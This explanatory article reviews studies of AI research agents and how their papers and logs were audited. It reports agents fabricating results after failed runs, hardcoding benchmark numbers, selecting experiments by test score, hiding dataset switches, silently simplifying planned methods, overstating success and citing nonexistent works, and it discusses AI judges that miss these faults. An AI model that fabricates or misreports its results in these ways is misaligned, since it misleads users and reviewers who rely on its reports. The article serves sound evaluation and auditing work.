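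AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and the shape metric alone in two. In the remaining 16 it used something else instead, such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse in either system. The choices were still arbitrary, and a reader of a single paper would not know that a different order in the prompt might have led to a different metric.

### Perfect scores on imperfect data

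To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A classifier that had learned the hidden rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%, because it would disagree with the flipped labels. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data.

AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. The researchers read the code and found that in these runs and one other, the system had used a sample of the supplied data or generated a new dataset. They found no training on test data. The planted errors limit accuracy on the supplied data to 80%, but new data without those errors has no such limit, so even a perfect score is possible.

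Agent Laboratory switched datasets in the same way in two of its 20 runs. The reason recorded in the logs for one of them was faster training or prototyping, but neither paper disclosed the switch. AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes omitted it too. When a paper leaves out the switch, readers will take a real score as a result on the dataset the user supplied. This misattribution is easy to miss when the score is less suspicious than 100%.

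Some public accounts of the audit differ from the published results. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk, Kasirzadeh says the systems looked at test data during training, but the paper reports that they did not. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, attributes to Shah the claim that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper documents undisclosed synthetic data and subsampling, which are serious faults, but it does not describe results reported without running an experiment.

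### Picking the winner by its test score

The clearest problem was how the systems chose between their own experiments. Both produce several candidates, and a language model then selects which one to develop or report. Sound practice is to make this choice using validation data, which are separate from the test data, and to run the final test only once. In both systems, the model also has access to the test scores when it makes the choice.

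Luo and colleagues measured the effect on 20 projects with five candidates each. At first, each project's candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. If the test scores had no influence, the systems should have kept choosing the same candidates.

Over 200 trials, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores less often when the candidate with the worst of these scores was the one with the best test score. The rate fell from 78.5% to 43.5% for Agent Laboratory and from 82% to 31.5% for AI Scientist-v2. AI Scientist-v2 had never chosen the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, but it then did so in 49% of trials.

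A careful human might also hesitate over a candidate that did well in validation and badly on the test, which is a good reason not to show the test score to whoever is choosing. The experiment doesn't measure how much the scores in these systems' actual papers are inflated. That depends on how many candidates the systems compare and how much the scores vary by chance.

The possible size of the effect is easy to work out for the film-review classifier. Suppose an agent tries ten changes to the training method, and none of them helps. Every version has a true accuracy of 89%, the same as ordinary training. The agent tests each version on 500 reviews, which gives a standard error of

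√(0.89 × 0.11 / 500) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. By chance, some versions will score above 89% and some below. For ten independent results, the highest is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

89% + 1.54 × 1.4% ≈ 91%.

If the agent reports only that version, it appears to have improved accuracy by two points. The chance that at least one of the ten useless versions reaches 91% is nearly 60%. With 20 versions, the expected best score rises to about 91.6%.

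If the agent used the same 500 reviews each time, the ten results would not be fully independent, because similar classifiers make many of the same mistakes. That overlap would reduce the inflation but not remove it. To get a fair estimate, the agent could choose the winner on one set of reviews and test it once on another, where its expected score would be 89%.

### The same fault in the paper and in the logs

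A paper that reports the 91% would show no sign of a problem, because the other nine results would appear only in the logs. Luo and colleagues tested their AI auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, on all four kinds of fault. For each kind, they prepared 200 projects, half of them with the fault. They gave the auditor either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Fault | Found from paper alone | Found with logs and code | False alarms from paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
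|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged data leakage more often in sound projects than in faulty ones. Access to the logs and code made it more than twice as likely to detect selection by test score, but it still missed a third of those cases.

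If one project in ten had a fault, an auditor with the overall rates in the table would flag about 78 of every 100 faulty projects and 270 of every 900 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would have a fault, so a person would have to check each one.

Real faults may also be harder to find than those in the test. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand and, for leakage, changed the logs to match. The auditor's instructions also described the fault it was looking for. The comparison strongly supports keeping logs and code, but gives much weaker support for letting a language model alone decide whether a project is sound.

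### The developers' replies

Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the audit's core findings were "worth taking seriously". According to NDTV, he also pointed out that current systems come with many warnings that people must supervise every stage. Jeff Clune, a senior researcher on AI Scientist-v2, agreed and said his team was not encouraging anyone to publish the output unchecked.

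Neither reply disputes the results. Both leave the user to catch the faults, and Shah said that finding them took "a lot of sleuthing". The accepted workshop paper suggests that adequate supervision takes much more than checking a finished manuscript for mistakes, since the system's developers found the misplaced penalty and the overlapping test data by reading the code and regenerating the dataset. Developers could also add a safeguard that needs no extra work from the user, by changing the scaffold so that the model choosing between experiments never sees their test scores.

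## MLR-Bench: invented results when the code fails

Most of the faults in AI Scientist-v2's work came from experiments that ran. MLR-Bench, a benchmark that researchers in Singapore and California released in May 2025, also shows what a coding agent did when an experiment would not run. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. That figure comes from ten tasks, but later accounts often repeat it without saying so.

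### From a workshop description to a paper

Each of the benchmark's 201 tasks is the description of a workshop at one of three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. The project page lists 73 tasks from 2023, 91 from 2024 and 37 from 2025. One task describes a workshop on trust in language models and lists topics such as explainability and error correction. It gives no research question, dataset or method, so the agent has to find all three.

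A simple scaffold called MLR-Agent takes the task through four stages:

1. **Idea.** A language model picks one topic and describes an idea in at most 200 words. For the workshop on trust, the idea was "TrustPath", a system that would detect a language model's errors, explain them to users and suggest corrections.
2. **Proposal.** A model with web search collects at least ten related papers. The first model then writes a proposal of about 2,000 words, including a method and a plan for testing it.
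3. **Experiments.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs the programs on a server with four graphics processors, then reports the results.
4. **Paper.** A model that can read figures writes the paper from the earlier stages' output.

Chen and colleagues tested six models on writing ideas and proposals: o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Ministral-8B. The first three also wrote papers. Claude Code ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results do not describe current agents.

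The AI reviewer, MLR-Judge, consists of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each scores the work from 1 to 10 against a written rubric, and the benchmark averages their scores. Unlike the reviewer in the first AI Scientist, which saw only the paper, MLR-Judge reads the execution records when it scores experiments, and the code as well as the paper when it scores a complete project.

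### Where the scores fall

| Stage | Tasks | Tested | Overall score | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 201 | six models | 7.68–8.11 | not scored |
| Proposal | 201 | six models | 7.50–8.17 | 7.03–7.90 |
| Experiments | 10 | Claude Code | no higher than 7.0 from either judge | a weak point for both judges |
| Paper writing | 10 | three models | 5.90–6.60 | 5.05–6.05 |
| Complete project | 10 | three models | 3.75–4.70 | 3.35–4.05 |

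The complete papers scored well for clarity, between 7.40 and 7.75. Their weakness was soundness, which covers whether the methods are appropriate and the results are real. No model's average overall score reached 6, which Chen and colleagues treat as the threshold for acceptance.

Each stage has its own rubric, so the table does not measure a decline on a single scale. A proposal can score well for a good plan that nobody has tried. The judges also had the code when they scored complete projects, which gave them more chances to find faults.

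Novelty scores for complete papers were around 7, but the written reviews were less favorable. One paper combined two known techniques: sampling several answers to see whether they agree, and estimating the model's uncertainty about each word. It did not explain what problem the combination would solve, and a human reviewer called such an idea "a trivial combination lacking clear motivation".

In their NeurIPS 2025 slides on the benchmark, Chen and colleagues add a second coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, which they found reliable at running experiments but poor at designing new ones. PaperNotes' *MLR-Bench*, a third-party summary, gives scores that fit this description. Codex scored higher than Claude Code on the soundness of its experiments (6.15 to 4.75) but lower on novelty (3.80 to 5.65), and the two tied overall at 4.95. An agent that attempts simpler experiments may have fewer failures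 to hide. Codex's advantage in soundness did not carry over to complete projects, for which PaperNotes lists a soundness score of 2.90 with Codex and 4.05 with Claude Code.

### Eight tasks out of ten

The 80% figure refers to ten tasks on which Claude Code ran the experiments. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real run. According to Chen and colleagues, the AI reviewers in MLR-Judge made this count, although human experts independently noticed some of the same problems.

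The rubric for experiments includes a yes-or-no question about "hallucinated" content, which it defines as fabricated or incorrect information that does not match the task, idea, literature review or proposal. A single invented table or a reported experiment that was never run would be enough for a "yes". The description of the eight cases mentions only synthetic and placeholder data, while the abstract refers more broadly to "fabricated or invalidated" results from "current coding agents".

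Even if the ten tasks had been a random sample, a result of eight out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the true rate. The researchers instead chose tasks that seemed suitable for testing experiments. All ten came from ICLR 2025 workshops, and seven were about trustworthy AI.

Papers that cite the result tend to omit its qualifications. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, write that the evaluated coding agents produced fabricated or unverified results in roughly 80% of cases. But *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, includes the sample size, describing the finding as eight of ten Claude Code tasks.

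In a separate count of errors, Chen and colleagues ran AI Scientist-v2 once on each of the ten tasks and compared its papers with MLR-Agent's. Two AI judges searched the papers for faked results, methods described but never implemented, incorrect citations and mathematical mistakes. Human annotators then checked the evidence for each alleged error.

On the ten tasks, faked results and unimplemented methods each appeared in more than half of MLR-Agent's papers and almost all of AI Scientist-v2's. Half of MLR-Agent's papers cited works that do not exist. The annotators worked from the AI judges' reports, so they could reject false accusations but were less likely to find errors that both judges had missed. This count is better evidence than the 80% figure that the problem was real and affected more than one scaffold, though it covers the same ten tasks.

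### From a failed run to a finding

Chen and colleagues traced one paper back through its logs to find out where its results came from:

1. The coding agent received the proposal and tried to run the experiment.
2. The run failed. In cases of this kind, the cause is often an error in the program or a missing software package.
3. The agent did not report the failure or stop. It generated simulated results instead.
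4. The paper presented the simulated results as experimental findings.
5. A human reviewer became suspicious because the paper's R² scores were unrealistic. MLR-Judge found the problem in the code.

R² measures how well a model predicts a quantity:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ is the prediction for it and ȳ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. An experienced reader knows roughly what R² to expect on a difficult problem, so an implausible value can reveal that an experiment was invented.

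More modest numbers would be harder to spot. Suppose the classifier's training program crashes in the film-review example. The agent could write a second program that draws random accuracies close to 91% for the new method and 84% for ordinary training, saves them to a results file and plots them. This program would finish without errors, and the variation between its supposed training runs would look natural. The model that writes the paper would then copy 91% correctly from the file, even though the number is invented.

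Such a result would also pass some of the safeguards described earlier. The number-matching checker of Alfaqeeh and colleagues would find the 91% in the results file. The developers of the first AI Scientist told their system to include only results it had observed, but the 91% would satisfy that instruction because it would be in the writing model's input. Someone has to read the program that produced the file to notice that it never trains a classifier.

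### Instructions that a failed experiment cannot satisfy

The prompt for the experimental stage includes the instruction "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data" and allows the agent to use a smaller subset of the data if the full dataset is too large.

The same prompt requires a complete set of results. The agent must debug its program until it runs without errors, run every baseline, and produce non-empty figures, including training curves and a comparison with the baselines. It must then write up tables, insights and conclusions. The write-up must also cover limitations, but the prompt has no instructions for what to do if the experiment cannot be completed.

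After a failed run, an agent could simulate the results and meet nearly every requirement except the ban on fake data, whereas reporting the failure would obey the ban but miss most of the other requirements. Missing figures are also much easier to notice than invented data. This conflict could plausibly explain the behavior, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the prompt with one that accepts a report of failure, so the prompt's effect is unknown.

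MLR-Bench hypothesizes that the invented results stem more from the agent than from the prompt. It suggests that Claude Code prioritizes output that looks complete and error-free, and has learned to get past computational obstacles by generating plausible results. The logs show that the agent produced simulated results after a failed run, despite the ban, but they don't show what it had learned in training or why it responded this way.

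Chen and colleagues also suggest that many ideas were not feasible, so the coding agent was given experiments it could not carry out. The scores offer some support, since feasibility was the lowest-scoring quality in the ideas of five of the six models and in the proposals of all six. MLR-Agent does not check whether a proposal is practical before passing it to Claude Code, and it cannot return to the idea stage if the experiment fails.

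These explanations are compatible but have different remedies. A feasibility check would reduce the number of failed experiments, though it would not make an agent report the remaining failures.

### What the reviewers noticed

MLR-Judge often detected invented results, and it found more of them than the human experts did. Both had access to the code, but the experts concentrated on the paper and relied on signs such as a score of 0.65 where random sampling should have given about 0.5. The AI judges gave an average soundness score of 3.73, and the human experts gave 4.42.

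The average hides a large disagreement between the two AI judges. They scored the same complete projects as follows:

| System and main model | Soundness, Gemini judge | Soundness, Claude judge | Overall, Gemini judge | Overall, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Agent, o4-mini | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| MLR-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| MLR-Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
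| AI Scientist-v2, o4-mini | 5.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Besides differing in strictness, the judges favored different systems, with Gemini strongly preferring AI Scientist-v2 and Claude strongly preferring MLR-Agent. Claude Code produced the experiments in MLR-Agent's papers, using the same model as the Claude judge. A bias toward its own work might explain Claude's preference, but Chen and colleagues did not test for one, and such a bias would not explain Gemini's preference.

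The Claude judge was even more lenient at the writing stage, where it gave the three models average overall scores between 7.0 and 7.6. Those papers were based on Claude Code's experiments, so many of them probably used invented data.

Chen and colleagues checked MLR-Judge against ten experts who had reviewed for major conferences, assigning two to each paper. The differences between the AI and human scores were not significantly different from the differences between the two humans' scores on any of the five measures. The researchers conclude that the AI judge is well aligned with human reviewers.

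That conclusion is too strong, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Matching two experts is also easy when they disagree widely with each other. And similar scores do not establish that the AI judge correctly identifies invented data. Establishing that would require checking each result it flags as invented against a reliable human audit.

### Newer models on the benchmark

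*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used MLR-Bench to test a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, before and after two rounds of further training. The training raised the model's score per output token to between 1.2 and 1.6 times the original on MLR-Bench and three other research benchmarks. Score per output token measures efficiency, so the increase doesn't show whether the model invented fewer results.

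Woo and colleagues reran the same ten tasks with MLR-Agent, AI Scientist-v2 and their own system, YouRA, using three later Claude models. Each cell gives the overall score, with soundness in parentheses.

| Model | MLR-Agent | AI Scientist-v2 | YouRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 (2.48) | 3.62 (3.45) | 4.20 (3.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.62 (3.05) | 4.28 (4.18) | 4.45 (4.58) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.42 (4.05) | 3.88 (3.32) | 5.05 (4.92) |

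Woo and colleagues averaged scores from four AI judges instead of two, so their scores cannot be compared with those from 2025. In the rerun, a better model raised MLR-Agent's scores considerably but did not consistently raise AI Scientist-v2's. No combination of agent and model reached an average score of 6.

YouRA's design addresses the sequence that Chen and colleagues found in the logs, in which a failed experiment ends up in the paper as a success. After each run, a separate detector looks for mock data and results typed directly into the code. If it finds any, the agent has to repair the experiment before the results can move to the next stage. If the repairs fail, the system can redesign the hypothesis or return to the research question, and it records the failure for later stages to use.

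Woo and colleagues report that YouRA's papers relied on real data more often than those of the other two systems. The result needs independent confirmation because they were evaluating their own system, with automated checks, on ten tasks. YouRA's lead in overall score is also small compared with the variation between tasks, particularly its lead over AI Scientist-v2 with Opus 4.5, which averaged 4.28 to YouRA's 4.45.

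## Batches of attempts: how many end in a sound paper

Three studies from 2026 count every attempt, including those that never become a paper, whereas people picked the manuscripts for the workshop test of AI Scientist-v2. An October 2025 conference also provides figures for AI-led papers from many teams.

### Three projects that failed

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper with as little scaffolding as possible. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. They shared a folder and could only read, write and list files and search the web. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, ran most of the experiments and wrote the paper from the outline.

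The idea agent made proposals by combining pairs of published papers from a collection of more than 135. The researchers narrowed these to four, with help from AI reviewers. For three of the four, they also asked the original papers' authors whether the idea was worth pursuing, and all three of those projects failed.

One project aimed to train agents that play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to work out an unfamiliar partner's signals. The researchers told the coding agent to put the whole method in a single file, but in two runs it wrote only a skeleton, which it described in its notes as "quick and safe". It also kept installing an unmaintained Hanabi package. The researchers specified a replacement, but when an unrelated error occurred, the coding agent blamed the replacement and went back to the old package. The project never got past this stage.

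Another project combined a planner, which searches a tree of possible moves, with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each move. The idea was to train them together so that the world model would be most accurate where the planner needed it. Claude Code wrote a planner that could handle only one situation at a time, then tried to feed it batches. After an hour, less than 1% of the training steps were complete. Because of the cloud service's time limits, Claude Code replaced the tree search with an actor-critic method, a standard technique in which one network picks actions and another estimates how good they are.

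The evaluation agent noticed the substitution and objected that the method's name was now misleading. It also found that the experiment could not have tested the hypothesis, because both the new method and the baseline almost never fell into a hole in FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice. Claude Code had also run the experiment with only one random seed.

The last of the three involved Dreamer, an established system that learns a world model by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The idea was to make it reconstruct a vision-language model's representation of each image instead. The plan used fixed recordings of random play, although Dreamer needs to learn from its own actions. Claude Code then rewrote Dreamer for a different software library and introduced further errors. Its code passed zeros in place of the real rewards, so the network that estimates rewards had nothing to learn.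 Another line prevented the new objective from training the world model, so the experiment never tested the idea. The baseline scored 95% below published results, and the evaluation agent recommended starting the implementation again.

A researcher on one of the source papers had warned that this approach was among the first they had tried, and that it can lose details needed for control. Researchers rarely publish failed trials like this, so a literature search would probably have missed it.

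### The idea that survived

The researchers chose the fourth idea mainly because it looked feasible, since it required data analysis but no complicated new model. It proposed to detect jailbreak attempts by asking a language model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. If a jailbreak sets the model's safety training against the user's instructions, some answers might comply and others refuse. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement:

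H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. If two of five answers refuse, two comply and one hedges, H is about 1.05. If all five refuse, H is 0.

The detector missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts. Well-trained models tend to refuse in nearly identical words, which gives an entropy close to zero, so the detector treated the prompts as harmless. This explained 73% to 97% of the misses.

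After the first test failed, the revision agent changed the question from whether the method works to why it fails. This useful backtracking produced seven new hypotheses. One largely restated the failed test's result, that simpler measures did better on the same benchmark. Others made predictions that the agents had not yet tested, for example about a second benchmark.

People still had to intervene, because the agents did not flag degenerate outputs or statistically insignificant results, and the first draft played down the study's limitations. The researchers then edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, one to tone down its claims. On the conference's disclosure form, they credited AI with at least 95% of the writing and described their own role as a "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. The 95% figure may be accurate as a share of the text, but removing an unsupported claim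 can matter more to a paper's soundness than writing several pages.

### Six recurring failures

Trehan and Chopra group the problems into six failure modes and list implementation drift as a main cause of all three failed projects. Drift is a form of scope reduction in which the agent replaces the planned method with a simpler or more familiar one when the work becomes difficult. In the tree-search project, Claude Code treated slow training as an error and removed it by switching to an easier method. The first AI Scientist had responded to time-outs by trying to extend the limit, which left the experiment intact. After drift, the experiment no longer tests the original question, and a reader may not be able to tell.

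The models also reported failed runs as successes, which Trehan and Chopra call "overexcitement". The evaluation agent often relied on Claude Code's reports about its own experiments instead of the raw logs, so overly optimistic claims could enter the paper unchecked. When writing, Claude Code would call the work "the first ever paper" in its field regardless of the results. The researchers suspect this comes from training models to be agreeable, but they did not test this.

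The other four failure modes are less dramatic:

- **Bias toward training data.** The coding agent preferred what was common in its training data to what its instructions said, as with the Hanabi package. In the jailbreak project, it loaded the usual prompt and response fields from a dataset and initially ignored a separate field with context for each prompt.
- **Memory and context.** Claude Code set its own values for training settings instead of looking them up in the plan. When writing, it overlooked the earliest project files, and the resulting draft was a list of experiments with no motivation.
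- **Too little domain knowledge.** For a task with continuous controls, the agents picked a baseline designed for discrete inputs.
- **Weak scientific taste.** The planning stage approved the tree-search experiment for six hours on one graphics processor, although experts had warned about its computing cost.

These categories overlap, and four projects are too few to show how common each one is. The researchers tried several remedies, such as checking code before running it and pointing the evaluator to raw outputs. They did not test the remedies separately, so it is unclear which of them helped the jailbreak project, or whether that project was easier.

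### Agents4Science

The jailbreak paper appeared at Agents4Science, an online conference in which AI systems were the main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organizers' account of the conference. Every paper needed an AI system as first author. People could be co-authors but had to disclose how much of the work the AI had done at each stage.

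The conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI reviewers scored each one from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organizers accepted 48, or 19% of the complete submissions. In more than half of the submissions, an automated check found at least one reference it could not match to a real publication.

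Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23% of submissions but only 15% of accepted papers. This implies that roughly one in eight of the almost fully automated papers were accepted, compared with about one in five of the others. With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance, and the figures rely on what authors chose to disclose.

Human reviewers considered some of the work technically correct but uncreative. The reviewer of the jailbreak paper called it sound and gave it 4, a borderline accept, noting that its method was borrowed and its contribution mainly a negative result. One AI reviewer gave the same paper the top score of 6 and found no significant weaknesses. Some human reactions were warmer, and an economics professor called a paper on simulated job markets "really interesting". However, the human reviewers saw only the papers that AI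 reviewers had scored highest, so their comments are little evidence about the rest.

### 117 papers from three agents

In a much larger test, reported in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to three coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent made three attempts on each of 13 computer-science topics, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 each. Eight topics, including computer vision, interpretability, privacy and generative models, were aimed at machine-learning conferences. The other five included causal learning, compilers and operating systems.

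The scaffold, ResearchArena, gave each agent a topic and short guidelines for ideas, experiments and writing, but no research question. The researchers then checked the papers in three ways:

1. Stanford's automated reviewer scored the manuscript alone. For comparison, it also scored 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025.
2. All three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results, and searched online for its references.
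3. Two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files together, concentrating on integrity because novelty is more subjective.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from paper alone (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs (0–10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
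| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned work missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per attempt | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours per attempt | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers had an average score between those of rejected human papers (5.34) and accepted ones (5.59). The reviewer barely separated the two human groups, so this is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. Zhang and colleagues also read the wording of the reviews and found that the reviewer favored accepting 52% of the rejected human papers, but 41% of Claude Code's, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's.

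### How the agents differed

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them. For one paper, about adapting image classifiers to new conditions, its program contained prewritten benchmark results and generated the results of individual runs by drawing random numbers close to them. In the 77% shown in the table, Zhang and colleagues also counted papers that described the wrong settings or claimed components that the code lacked, and some mismatched numbers may be misattributed rather than invented.

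Claude Code was more ambitious than Codex but less reliable. One of its papers claimed to test compiler optimizations on 87 programs, but the files supported only 20. Another had a real insight about causal discovery, the problem of inferring causes from data, though the supporting evidence was weak. The paper found that a program can detect some violated assumptions from the distribution of the data, but that its checks for structural violations did little better than chance.

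Codex mostly wrote small empirical studies and often labeled them pilots. A typical one tested an idea about image recognition with one model on one small dataset. Because Codex planned less, it had fewer unfinished experiments to cover up, but also less to report. Of its 39 papers, 2 contradicted their files, 3 had bad references, 16 were underpowered and 8 departed from their plans, so at least 10 had none of these faults. A paper can avoid all four and still fall short of a leading conference's standard, for example because it repeats earlier work or omits the most relevant comparison.

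The guidelines told agents to record any step they could not run in a file named "SKIPPED.md" and to report negative results honestly. MLR-Bench's prompt had no such instructions for handling failed experiments. Kimi Code's record shows that these instructions are not enough to prevent fabrication, but measuring their effect would require comparing runs with and without them. The guidelines may also have contributed to the underpowered experiments, because they told agents to use a fixed random seed and the audit counted reliance on one seed as a possible sign of an underpowered study.

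When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on the eight machine-learning topics with more powerful processors, its average score with code and logs fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. Codex had planned small experiments to begin with, so this result may not apply to an agent that runs out of computing time.

### What "none reached the bar" means

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. When reviewers could inspect the code, the best paper averaged 6 out of 10, below the guidelines' acceptance threshold of 8. The audit is evidence that many of the papers are weak, but no independent conference referees judged them.

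The threshold is also hard to interpret because the agents did not review any human papers with their code and logs. Some accepted human papers might fail such a review too. Codex gave the same papers an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. The average depended more on which agent reviewed the papers than on which agent wrote them. Codex also gave its own papers low scores, so the gap between reviewers does not come mainly from agents favoring their own work.

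Scores were lower in the review with files than in the manuscript-only review. Access to the files may have caused the drop, but so may the change in reviewers and their instructions. The contradictions found by direct inspection are stronger evidence, because anyone with the released files can check them.

### Ten acceptances under human review

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite *MLReplicate* (2026) as evidence that fabricated claims can pass automated review. In that study, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues gave six research systems the topics of eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025. The systems included Agent Laboratory and both versions of The AI Scientist. All six also received each paper's hypotheses, experimental design and key findings, so the questions were much less open than in ResearchArena.

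Of the 48 intended manuscripts, 3 never appeared and 8 were shorter than three pages. After people corrected formatting and citations, three AI reviewers assessed the remaining 37 and accepted 10. Agent Laboratory produced five of the accepted papers, while AI Scientist-v2 produced none, despite its earlier workshop success.

Each accepted paper then went to three human reviewers, who knew that AI had written it. Every system's average rating fell between reject and borderline reject, and only two reviews, both of papers from the same system, reached borderline accept. The reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. The study's results section applies this figure to individual evaluations, although the abstract could be read as applying it to papers.

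CycleResearcher had the lowest rate of such claims, 33%. It writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental results in them must be invented. The rate may be low because the reviewers missed some invented results, or because the papers made few experimental claims, as purely theoretical and position papers do.

Gaddipati and colleagues also found that the least resource-intensive system did better with human reviewers than the most resource-intensive one, which used 38 times as many input tokens. They conclude that a system's design matters more than how much computing it uses. The comparison is suggestive, but the systems also used different language models, and the human reviewers saw only papers that AI reviewers had already accepted.

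Most of the systems ran on models from 2024 or early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. The 117-paper study is better evidence about agents from early 2026, though newer models have since replaced those too.

### Where attempts drop out

| Batch | Started or submitted | Complete papers | Passed AI review | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agent pipeline | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 accepted |
| Agents4Science | 315 | 253 | 79 | 48 accepted |
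| ResearchArena | 117 | 117 | 23 | none at top-conference level |
| Eight ICML topics | 48 | 37 | 10 | no system averaged an accept |

The 23 papers in the ResearchArena row are those that Stanford's reviewer seemed to favor accepting. The rows use different standards of acceptance, and Agents4Science counts only what people chose to submit, so pooling the rows would not give a meaningful success rate.

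Attempts fail at different stages in different systems. The first AI Scientist lost many ideas before it had a working experiment, whereas every ResearchArena attempt ended in a paper, including those with contradictory results or missing experiments. Finishing a paper therefore showed little about whether the ResearchArena agents' work was sound, and reviewers had to do most of the selection.

In Trehan and Chopra's pipeline, people decided to end most of the failed experiments. A system built to continue until it had a manuscript could probably have written up the FrozenLake result, in which two methods performed equally well on a game too easy to distinguish them. ResearchArena's higher completion rate is therefore not, on its own, evidence of better research.

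## Where agents succeeded: measurable targets and supervised laboratory work

Agents have produced their best research on problems where a program can measure progress. An agent still has to choose a method and test it, but it learns within hours whether the method worked. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two questions without such a measure. The agents completed the engineering, but experts rejected both of the papers they wrote.

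The simplest measurable target is a published result. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's findings from the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling 15 months later. Improving on a published result is harder, because the agent also needs a better method.

### One win in 15 runs

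In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks from papers that leading conferences had highlighted in 2025. For each task, they kept the paper's datasets, scoring programs and baselines but removed its new method. The agent had to devise its own method and beat the strongest baseline. The removed method's results served as a human expert reference.

The main agent ran on GPT-5 and attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run. It could search the web, but the researchers blocked pages about the original papers. The agent beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs. On average it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Most sub-tasks repeat a test on another dataset or in another setting.

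In the table, higher scores are better. Two of the tasks have two measures each.

| Task | Baseline | Removed method | Agent's best run | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 | 30.75 |
| Analyzing materials-science text | 84.40 | 85.35 | 41.85 | 13.95 |
| Finding the text that matches an image | 60.65 | 63.35 | 58.95 | 37.42 |
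| Finding the image that matches a text | 69.90 | 70.30 | 70.00 | 46.57 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, measure A | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 | 0.329 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, measure Z | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 | 0.337 |
| Controlling simulated robots | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 | 580 |

Some failures look like near misses unless they are compared with the baseline. On the first task, the agent's best run reached 91% of the removed method's accuracy, but the baseline it started from had already reached almost 99%.

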